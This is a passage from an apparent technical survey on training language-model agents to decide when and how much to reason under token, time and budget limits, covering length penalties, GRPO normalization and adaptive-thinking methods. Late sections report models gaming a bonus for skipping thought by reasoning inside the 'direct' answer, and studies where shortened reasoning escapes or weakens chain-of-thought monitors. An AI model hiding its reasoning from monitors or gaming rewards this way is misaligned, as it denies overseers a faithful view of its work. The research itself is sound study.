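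Two details keep training stable. First, responses within the limit incur no penalty. When Liu and colleagues used the textbook penalty, $L/B - 1$, which keeps rewarding brevity below the limit, responses collapsed to a few useless tokens early in training. Second, the ceiling on the multiplier prevents a wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and the longest possible response is 4,000, the ceiling is 1, because at that ceiling a correct answer of maximum length earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong one. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another reason to limit the multiplier, which can grow large enough to destabilize training if the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint.

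Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 2,000 tokens. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, while its average token use fell from 5,176 to 2,462. Tighter limits reduced accuracy further. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the model used 1,643 tokens and scored 47.1%.

*Leash* (2025) also raises the length penalty when the average length exceeds a target and lowers it when the average falls below. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty based on accuracy, raising it while accuracy holds and lowering it when accuracy drops. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimizes length while keeping accuracy above a threshold. This suits a designer who knows what error rate is tolerable but not how much reasoning is needed to achieve it.

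### Average limits, hard limits and remaining budgets

A limit on average token use does not limit the tokens used for any particular user. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on each of nine invoices and 11,000 on the tenth averages 2,000. That may be a good use of tokens if the tenth invoice is difficult, but whoever is waiting for it will wait much longer. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with a limit of 2,000 used 1,556 tokens per problem on one benchmark and 3,976 on AIME, a harder competition. Its overall average in testing was above 2,000 because the limit applied to the training problems.

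A hard limit applies to every episode, and the simplest way to enforce it is to stop the agent when it reaches the limit. The agent may then have done most of the work without producing a result. To avoid this, it needs access to its remaining budget, so that it can finish early, skip an optional check or combine several operations.

A budget-conditioned policy receives this information as part of its input. At step $t$ it chooses an action from

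$$\pi(a_t \mid x, h_t, b_t, B_0)$$

where $x$ is the task, $h_t$ is the history so far, $B_0$ is the total budget and $b_t$ is what remains. After each action the environment subtracts the action's cost from $b_t$ and writes the new figure into the next observation. Because the budget is an input, one trained policy can serve users with different budgets. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent this way and includes a reward for the fraction of the budget it saves, which only correct answers can earn. That encourages the agent to economize even when the budget is generous, whereas other designs treat anything below the limit as free.

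### Eleven rewards compared

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared these designs directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent handles everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. A budget limited the number of steps, app calls or tokens. They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms that the agent navigates through text, with a limit on turns. They trained each policy on one kind of resource with six budget sizes, and the prompt stated the total and remaining budget at every step.

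One of the eleven rewards counted only task success, while the other ten also depended on spending. In the table, $r$ is task success, $c$ is spending as a fraction of the budget, $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The third column gives the score for completing the task while spending 150% of the budget. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, to the highest rate of success within budget among the ten at each budget size.

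| Reward | Formula | Success at 150% of budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | $r - \tfrac{1}{2}\min([c-1]_+, 1)$, minus a learned price if $c > 1$ | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | $r$ if $c \le 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | $r - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $r + 1 - 2\sigma(2[c-1]_+)$ | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | $r - \sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | $r\,e^{-2[c-1]_+}$ | 0.37 | 4.32 |
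| Gate-Neg | $r$ if $c \le 1$, otherwise −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | $r$, minus a learned price if $c > 1$ | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stop the rollout at the limit, then score $r$ | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | $r - \tfrac{1}{2}\min([c-1]_+, 1)$ | 0.75 | 14.01 |

The learned price in Rate and Dual is a Lagrange multiplier that limits how often the agent exceeds its budget, rather than its average effort. Each budget size has its own multiplier, which rises when more than 5% of rollouts at that size exceed the budget. With a single pooled constraint, the agent could exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying within generous ones.

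Telling a model its budget did little without training. Given 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the better budget rewards helped more. Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model with budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested it with budgets of 4 to 36, and the gains carried over to budgets it had never seen. The gains also persisted on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and, without retraining, on ASTRA, a separate personal-assistant benchmark.

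Three of the budget-trained policies also combined more app calls into each step when the budget was tighter, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The policy trained on success alone made about one call per step regardless of the budget. All of them had received the same advice in the prompt to combine calls, so training seems to have taught the agents when to follow it.

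Of the rewards, Gate-Neg generally kept the agent within budget most often, but the agent succeeded less often than with Gate, possibly because it became too hesitant near the limit. Gate beat Trunc, although both give no reward for a success that exceeds the budget. Gate lets the rollout continue past the limit, so training can discourage the actions that exceeded the budget, which never occur with Trunc. Linear-Mag probably did badly because its penalty is too mild, since a success at 150% of the budget still receives a reward of 0.75.

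Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training for Linear-Mag with different random seeds, its results at medium budgets varied by about ten percentage points. The difference between Dual and Gate is therefore too small to show which is better, but the advantage of Sigmoid-Gate over Linear-Mag at tight and medium budgets persisted across seeds.

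Gate may not do as well under harder constraints either. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving model with a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation, such as an at-fault collision. The model's score on ordinary scenes fell from 0.651 before this training to 0.612 after it. With learned multipliers instead, it scored 0.774. If every rollout in a group commits a serious violation, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

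No policy in the budget study always stayed within its limit, so a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Reasoning up to a separate allowance did not count against the step and app-call budgets, so only the agents with token budgets had to weigh reasoning against acting. None of the agents could zoom in on a screen or ask a person for help.

### How GRPO magnifies a small price

A price can look negligible and still dominate training, because of the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the agent answers a question eight times and is right every time. Four answers take 1,000 tokens and four take 2,000. At a price of 0.00001 per token, the short answers score 0.99 and the long ones 0.98. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are

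$$\frac{0.99 - 0.985}{0.005} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.98 - 0.985}{0.005} = -1$$

If four answers had been right and four wrong, with no price on tokens, the scores would be 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces saving 1,000 tokens as strongly as getting the answer right.

Lowering the price doesn't help. When every answer is correct, the score is $1 - \lambda L_i$, and the advantage is

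$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda (L_i - \bar{L})}{\lambda \, \text{std}(L)} = -\frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\text{std}(L)}$$

The price cancels in such a group, so any positive price has the same effect, however small. These groups become more common as the agent improves.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the normalization-amplification problem and describe it for discounts, which create the same tiny differences. They fix it by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become +0.005 and −0.005, a hundredth of the ±0.5 that separates right from wrong. Lamb and colleagues used the same fix, which is part of a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

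The division is fairly harmless when every reward is 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, for such rewards in a group of eight, its effect is within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. With fractional rewards, the distortion can be many times larger. In one recommendation experiment with fractional rewards, training diverged after about 850 steps, although another model, trained with a control on length, was stable.

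Centring without dividing has drawbacks. It makes the training signal noisier, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and it removes the extra weight that dividing gives to very hard and very easy tasks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates this weight for large groups as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. With division, a small improvement on a task that the agent solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time, whereas without division the two count equally.

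A further problem arises when a group contains wrong answers that score zero and incur no penalty. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and both take 2,000 tokens. The group then averages only 500 penalised tokens per answer, so centring treats both correct answers as 1,500 tokens too long, even though they are the same length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this the dilution of the length baseline. It is worst early in training, when few answers are correct. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a large enough penalty can even give a correct but high-effort rollout a negative advantage, so that training discourages it.

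Other fixes keep the division. Girgis and colleagues normalize success and each cost separately and only then combine them. In the example of eight correct answers, success contributes nothing, and length contributes ±1 times whatever weight the designer or the multiplier gives it, so a small weight stays small. On grade-school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, combining the rewards first led to answers of 120 tokens and 73.1% accuracy. Normalizing them separately led to 257 tokens and 88.7%. The disadvantage is that the weight no longer applies per token, so a group whose answers differ by ten tokens feels the same pressure as one whose answers differ by a thousand. (HDPO, a method covered later, also keeps accuracy and efficiency apart.)

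*FrogNano* discards groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed, based on task reward before any penalty. This removes the eight-answer problem, but tasks that the agent always solves then no longer train it to be brief, and those are probably the tasks where it could save the most effort.

The practical effect of this choice is less certain. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several ways of normalizing on a 1-billion-parameter model and found little difference between them, with final accuracies from 49.7% to 53.7%. But the experiment lasted only 80 steps and compared accuracy, whereas the distortion described here would appear first in length.

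### Easy and hard tasks

A uniform price is a penalty that takes the same amount off the reward for each token, whether the task is easy or hard. An agent that knew the value of each computation would still think longer about hard tasks, where thinking helps more, and stop early on easy ones. An agent in training doesn't know this yet. On a hard task, extra reasoning lowers the reward in every rollout where the penalty applies, but its benefit appears only in the few that succeed. The easiest way to raise the reward may therefore be to write less on every task. Kassenaar and colleagues make this criticism of discounts, and in their three-mode model, as in the earlier AdaptThink, the agent chooses how much to think about each question.

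The length penalty can also depend on difficulty. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for answering questions about videos, multiplies its penalty by the fraction of attempts in the group that solved the task. For a response of 512 tokens, the penalty is about 0.20 if all the attempts succeed and about 0.05 if only a quarter do. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) instead gives harder problems a longer target length and penalizes only the excess. Both methods estimate difficulty from the agent's own success rate, so they can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, and the agent may reason at length about an invoice whose total is unreadable.

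A uniform limit has the same weakness. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) divides the token limit by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. A limit of 4,000 gives a ratio of 2 for a task that takes 2,000 tokens and 0.2 for one that takes 20,000. When the ratio is far below 1, successes are too rare to learn from, and when it is very high, the model already succeeds and each round of training adds little. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient at ratios between 1.5 and 2, which no single limit can provide for both tasks.

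### Tokens, seconds and human minutes

An agent that can think, look, retrieve and ask uses up several resources at different rates, so each resource needs its own price:

$$R = r - \lambda_{\text{tok}} N - \lambda_{\text{sec}} T - \lambda_{\text{hum}} M$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $T$ the seconds until the task is finished, and $M$ the minutes of a person's attention. Suppose a company values a correct invoice payment at €5 and gives it a reward of 1. If tokens cost €10 per million, the tokens in a 50-token question to the bookkeeper reduce the reward by 0.0001. If the bookkeeper earns €30 an hour and takes a minute to answer, that minute reduces it by 0.1, a thousand times as much. With a price on tokens alone, asking would be almost free, and the agent would learn to ask about nearly every invoice.

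Time needs a separate penalty from tokens because the harm from waiting depends on the situation. An hour's delay hardly matters for an invoice due next week, but may mean a late fee for one due today. The designer also can't calculate time from token counts, since it depends on tool calls, hardware and how long others take to reply.

The size of the cost penalty also affects which kind of help an agent uses. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* trained small models that could query external systems of differing cost, with cost penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The models learned to query repeatedly at all three settings, but they used the more expensive systems more at the lowest penalty. In the budget study, agents also needed different habits to save different resources. For example, combining several app calls in one step saves steps but not calls. Lamb and colleagues therefore trained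 a separate policy for each resource and left managing several at once to future work.

A designer who can't put a price on a minute of the bookkeeper's time may find it easier to set separate limits. For example, the agent could be allowed to interrupt the user for at most 10% of invoices and take at most a minute on average. Each limit then has its own multiplier, as in the method of Girgis and colleagues. If the agent is fast but asks too often, the multiplier on questions rises and the multiplier on time falls towards zero.

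## Deciding whether to think before answering a question

In the simplest case, the model chooses once, when it receives a question, whether to reason first or answer straight away. It gets no new information while it reasons, so researchers can measure what reasoning adds by having the same model answer the same question both ways.

Reasoning models write their thoughts between an opening and a closing marker, then write the answer. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the choice of whether to think to a single token. The prompt ends with the opening marker. If the model's first token is the closing marker, the model goes straight to the solution. Any other first token starts a chain of thought. A direct answer still includes the solution steps but omits the false starts and double-checking. Before AdaptThink training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of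 280 tokens for a direct answer and 978 with thinking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Models can often skip thinking without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. Its direct answers were about as accurate as its answers after thinking on the three easiest levels, and slightly more accurate on the easiest.

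### A bonus for skipping

AdaptThink's aim is to skip thinking as often as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of the original model. Zhang and colleagues turn this constraint into a fixed bonus, $\delta$, for skipping. The advantage of a response $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{skipped}]$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's success rate on that question over 16 attempts. The last term adds $\delta$ (0.05 by default) only if the thinking block is empty. Because the formula doesn't divide by a standard deviation, this small bonus isn't scaled up.

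Averaging over the responses in each mode shows when training makes skipping more likely:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{think}} \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{R}_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$$

So skipping wins only if it loses less than $\delta$ in accuracy, compared both with thinking now and with the original model. Take an easy and a hard problem, with invented success rates:

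| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's success rate | 95% | 50% |
| Success rate with thinking | 96% | 50% |
| Success rate of direct answers | 94% | 20% |
| Average advantage of thinking | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average advantage of a direct answer | +0.04 | −0.25 |

On the easy problem, answering directly lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, which is less than the 5-point bonus for doing so, so training favours it. On the hard problem, it lowers accuracy by 30 points, so training favours thinking. If neither mode ever solves a problem, both are equally accurate and training still favours answering directly, which is sensible because thinking would be wasted.

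The model loses the 0.05 bonus whether it thinks for 500 tokens or 15,000, so once it has started to think, the bonus gives it no reason to be brief.

The rule also holds only on average. In training, each problem gets 16 responses, eight per mode, so the measured success rates move in steps of 12.5 points and a 5-point bonus can only break ties. Training goes through its 40,000 problems just once, so the model can't learn the right choice for each problem separately and has to learn which kinds of problem are safe to answer directly.

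The original model almost never closes the thinking block immediately, so ordinary sampling would produce no direct answers to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token, using the closing marker for half the responses and a typical opening word such as "Alright" for the other half. The model writes everything after that, and the update uses importance sampling to correct for the forced token. *When2Think* (2026) still uses the empty thinking block and the even split, and stops forcing the first token once training ends.

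For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing $\delta$ had these effects, relative to the original model with thinking:

| $\delta$ | Accuracy, average of three tests | Response length | Direct answers on GSM8K | On MATH500 | On AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −32.8% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 points | −53.0% | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 points | −64.5% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% |

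A 7-billion-parameter model trained with $\delta$ = 0.05 gained 2.3 points and shortened its responses by 40.1%. It answered 99.6% of GSM8K questions directly but only 6.3% of AIME questions. This behavior also generalized to MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, where both models skipped thinking on about 16% of questions and cut their average response length by more than 30%.

These gains combine the effects of choosing whether to think and of extra training, which the original model did not have. A fairer comparison is with another method that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same data, which always thinks but penalizes length. It raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.0 points and shortened its responses by 25.3%. Most of the accuracy gain at $\delta$ = 0.05 may therefore come from the training itself, while the ability to skip thinking probably accounts for much of the additional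 reduction in tokens.

### Why one mode takes over

Without forced sampling or some other safeguard, training tends towards mode collapse, a stable state in which the model always makes the same choice. A mixture of modes is unstable because, as Kassenaar and colleagues explain, the choice reinforces itself. If one mode earns slightly more reward, the model samples it more often and training strengthens it more often. The other mode soon appears too rarely for the model to learn where it would have been better.

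Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* that GRPO can add a push towards direct answers. A higher reward for direct answers, like a length penalty, can give correct chains of thought a negative advantage. Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so the first token of a 300-token answer carries about 33 times as much weight as the first token of a 10,000-token response.

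Xu and colleagues compute advantages from correctness alone, then add a small bonus for correct direct answers, so that correct reasoning never gets a negative advantage. They also give long responses more weight and strengthen the signal on the token that determines whether the model thinks or answers directly. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which had already learned both ways of responding from examples, scored 3.6 points higher and used 43.9% fewer tokens than a version that always thinks. AdaptThink, from the same starting point, matched the always-thinking version's accuracy with 39.9% fewer tokens.

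Collapse also happens outside mathematics. *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about documents, some as simple as which department issued a memo. Under plain GRPO, the model soon stopped thinking about any of them. *AdaThinking-E* therefore trains the mode token separately from the rest of the response, using the token's entropy. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, from zero when it is certain of one mode to a maximum when both are equally likely. Early in training, the reward favours high entropy, so the model tries both modes. Later it favours low entropy, so the model settles on one mode for each kind of question.

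Wang and colleagues also weight this reward by each mode's accuracy, but the comparison is unreliable when one mode has far fewer samples than the other. For example, if 13 of 15 answers with thinking were correct and the only direct answer was also correct, the raw rates of 87% and 100% would favour direct answers because of a single response. In such cases, their method instead favours the mode the model already chooses more often.

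On a mixture of image tasks, the model can collapse into either always thinking or never thinking. *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats thinking as a tool that the model may call before answering. The reward penalises a mode if it was both overused and less accurate in the previous batch. During training, the model also answers each question several times in each mode, and the reward favours choosing the mode that did clearly better. This comes close to measuring the value of computation directly, but it requires extra answers for every training question.

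A model can also keep thinking every time, even when training penalises long reasoning. In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter shopping assistant on pairs of better and worse responses, penalising long reasoning most where the model usually succeeds. One version still thought before every tool call, and got 63.8% of calls right using 452 tokens on average. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the better response cut thinking to 6.1% of calls and raised accuracy to 89.2%, using 88 tokens on average. These figures are for single tool calls, so they don't measure how often the assistant completed the customer's request.

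### Three modes instead of two

Kassenaar and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter model choose how much to think as well as whether to. Its first word is NoThink, Short or Long. A correct answer that takes $L$ further tokens earns

$$1.3 \times 0.99984^{L} \ \text{(NoThink)}, \qquad 1.2 \times 0.99994^{L} \ \text{(Short)}, \qquad 1 \ \text{(Long)}$$

A wrong answer receives a reward of 0, and a response that names no mode receives −0.5. Under this reward scheme, NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from about 800 to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.

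These rewards don't stop the model from writing "Short" and then reasoning at length. An earlier version with only Short and Long did this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it failed. No puzzles needed long reasoning, so the model had no useful distinction to learn between the two modes. It collapsed to a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps in every configuration, and the reward settings determined which one. Even when it always chose Short, its responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, as long as those labelled Long.

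The three-mode version therefore counts an answer as wrong in training if it is longer than 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short. With these caps, some problems need Long. Kassenaar and colleagues also moved to MATH, a set of competition problems whose difficulty varies much more.

A balance term keeps all three modes in use:

$$\hat{A}_i = A_i + \beta\,\big(\tfrac{1}{3} - f\big)$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of freely chosen responses that use the same mode as response $i$, and $\beta$ starts at 1. If 60% of responses choose Short and 10% choose NoThink, the corrections are about −0.27 for Short and +0.23 for NoThink. Negative corrections apply only to wrong answers and positive corrections only to correct ones, so balancing never penalizes a correct answer. The correction fades out later in training because a fixed target of one third would be wrong for a workload of mostly easy questions.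 For the first 45 of 90 steps, the method also forces two of every eight responses into each mode.

By the end of training, the model used NoThink for 20% of responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. On MATH500, it used NoThink mainly for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although its training did not include the difficulty labels.

For comparison, Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always use one mode. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens over three training runs, and the AIME column averages the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

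| Policy | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.796 (4,743) | 0.831 (1,930) | 0.248 (12,266) |
| Always NoThink | 0.668 (1,096) | 0.757 (336) | 0.121 (3,768) |
| Always Short | 0.727 (2,030) | 0.756 (440) | 0.192 (7,259) |
| Always Long | 0.802 (4,507) | 0.837 (1,665) | 0.264 (11,881) |
| Chooses a mode | 0.782 (2,810) | 0.781 (459) | 0.249 (10,716) |

On MATH500, the model that chooses whether to think used 41% fewer tokens than the untrained model and scored 1.4 percentage points lower. Sending a random 31% of the questions to the always-Long model and the rest to the always-Short model would use the same number of tokens and score about 0.751. The model that chooses scored 0.782, so picking the right questions added about three points.

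By the same calculation, a random mixture of always-NoThink and always-Long would score 0.764 on GSM8K, compared with the model's 0.781, so choosing still helped on a test the model had not trained for. The model used 76% fewer tokens than before training but lost five percentage points of accuracy. On AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning, a random mixture would score about 0.246, so good choices could add little. The tests did not enforce the caps, which may make the two brief modes look slightly better than they are.

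### Thinking inside the answer

AdaptThink's bonus depends only on the first token, so a model can close the empty thinking block, qualify for the bonus, and then reason at length in its supposedly direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of such reasoning in the first training stage of AutoThink, another method for choosing when to think. On AIME 2024, direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers with thinking.

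Zhang and colleagues checked whether AdaptThink's direct answers still contained reasoning by searching them for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In the smaller model, 7.9% of direct answers contained such words, about the same as before training. In the larger model, the share rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. But the search would miss reasoning that doesn't use those words. When Gan and colleagues tested the smaller model on harder problems, its direct answers averaged 2,281 tokens.

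A single length limit for all direct answers works poorly, because even without thinking, a solution to a hard problem can be longer than the thinking for an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after the thinking block when it does think. If those solutions take 400, 500 and 600 tokens, a direct answer to the same question may take up to 1,000.

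| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Direct, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Direct, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

These rewards imply a different rule from AdaptThink's. If direct answers within the limit succeed with probability $p$ and thinking with probability $q$, a direct answer earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, so it pays to skip when

$$p > \frac{1+q}{3}$$

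For a question that thinking solves 95% of the time, a direct answer needs to succeed only 65% of the time. When thinking succeeds 50% of the time, a direct answer must do equally well, and when thinking succeeds 20% of the time, a direct answer must succeed 40% of the time. The rule therefore lets direct answers be less accurate than thinking on easy questions but requires them to be more accurate on hard ones, whereas AdaptThink allows the same loss of accuracy on all questions.

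On five mathematics tests, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's direct answers averaged 837 tokens, and fewer than 10% contained telltale words. Thinkless, which first trains a model on about two million examples of both formats, gave even shorter direct answers, averaging 402 tokens, but preparing and training on that many examples takes far more computation. Gan and colleagues' method raised average accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0% and cut average length from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Most of that saving must have come from shorter thinking rather than skipped thinking, because on AIME 2024 the model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its responses, yet its average length halved.

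A model can move its reasoning into the answer even when training gives no bonus for skipping the thinking step. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a no-think mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of them with GRPO in no-think mode only. The prompt always contained an empty thinking block, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words and phrases that signal second thoughts rose from 1.3 per response to 13.

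The model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading and writing, also moved towards those of thinking mode. The shift along that direction was 56% of the original difference between the modes. To test whether this shift caused the accuracy gain, Zhu and colleagues took the small part of the activations that best separates the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values. That removed 75% of the gain, while replacing an equally large part chosen without regard to the modes removed 22%. Putting the trained model's values into the original model transferred half the gain.

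*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) found a similar effect with different models and training methods. In nine trained models that had improved in no-think mode and shifted towards thinking mode, 42% to 79% of the improvement depended on that shift.

Zhu and colleagues suggest this happens because correct answers tended to look slightly more like thinking than incorrect answers to the same question, so rewarding correct answers also rewards thinking. If a model chooses whether to think first, its direct answers can therefore become more accurate during training because they contain more reasoning. Researchers need to count all the tokens in a response, since the share of empty thinking blocks can rise while the model reasons as much as before.

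### What a reader of the reasoning loses

Written reasoning also lets people check a model's work. A bookkeeper who wonders why the invoice agent paid account A can read its reasoning, or an automated monitor, usually another language model, can scan it for problems. If the agent skips thinking, there may be no reasoning to check, and if it reasons in its answer instead, a monitor that reads only the thinking block will miss that reasoning.

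The evidence is mixed on how much harder shorter reasoning is to monitor. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared eight ways of changing how a 4-billion-parameter model reasons. With methods that produced longer output, the model tended to resist misleading hints better (a correlation of 0.73), and its reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. But the comparison covers only eight methods on one model, and the methods that shorten reasoning also differ in other ways.

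Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason more briefly, using a hard length limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same question. They measured faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. If an observer predicts 70% of answers without the reasoning and 80% with it, faithfulness is 10/30, or 33%. Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something added to the question, such as a user's opinion, changed the answer.

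Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models became less consistent, and no explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. One model's reasoning on diabetes cases still listed blood glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. It gave the same answer in 83.5% of repeated attempts, down from 99.4%.

Monitorability held up better. When the added information was a user's views, a monitor could still detect their influence almost as well, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortened reasoning often began by summarising who the user was and what they believed. Monitoring was harder on medical questions with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer. At the tightest length target, the monitoring score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87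 to 0.62 on one. On another, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the misleading sentence in 40% of the responses that followed it, compared with 6% before training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its usual length than on how many tokens were left. None of their methods trained a model to choose when to skip thinking, and none of their tests involved an agent carrying out a task. Until someone runs those tests, a developer who needs explanations for certain decisions, such as payments, would be safer requiring them than letting a policy trained to save tokens decide when to give them.

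### Who makes the choice in deployed models

A user or developer can choose whether the model thinks by changing a setting, a separate router can send each question to a suitable model, or the model itself can decide. Qwen3 lets the developer switch thinking on or off through the prompt's template. Routing requires training and maintaining a router, and often several models. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, RouteLLM, which sends each question to either a thinking or a non-thinking model, used 24.4% fewer tokens than always thinking at the larger model size but lost 6.8 points of accuracy. Their single model used fewer tokens than RouteLLM and was more accurate.

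Anthropic's current models mostly decide for themselves, within a setting that the developer controls. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic states that the model determines when and how much to think, while an effort parameter controls how deeply. A developer can't switch thinking off or set a fixed budget of thinking tokens, and a request that tries to do either returns an error. The smaller models leave the developer somewhat more control, according to Anthropic's table of thinking settings and Anthropic's list of default effort levels:

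| Model | Default effort | Can the developer switch thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only up-front thinking, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |

AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the documentation for using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, states that letting the model decide "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget of thinking tokens, but gives no figures. These pages don't describe how Anthropic trains its models to make this choice, so they don't show whether the training uses anything like AdaptThink's bonus or the three-mode rewards.

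## Deciding when to think during a long task

When a model answers a single question, it decides once whether to think, and the thinking helps only that answer. In a long task, it decides again at every turn (one action and the observation that follows), and each decision affects later ones. If the invoice agent plans at the start to open the invoice, check the account and then pay, it can follow that plan for several turns without writing another. If it picks an account without thinking, it may pay the wrong one and need ten more turns to get the money back. All the turns also share one token budget, so tokens used to find the right menu can't be used to check the total.

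Thinking less can therefore make a task more expensive, and thinking too much early on can leave too little for the end.

### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, separate what a new plan adds from what it costs. The benefit is

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}})\big] - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context at turn $t$, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the plan it is already following, and $V$ is the reward it can expect from then on. The average covers the different plans $p_{\text{new}}$ that it might write. (Despite the similar name, this is not the advantage in GRPO, which compares whole rollouts.) Replanning is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds

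$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The last term is the harm from instability. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan may drop a good one halfway or go back and forth between two goals. This harm grows with how often the agent plans and how poor its plans are. The benefit of a new plan usually grows as the old one ages, and a detailed list of moves goes out of date sooner than a general aim.

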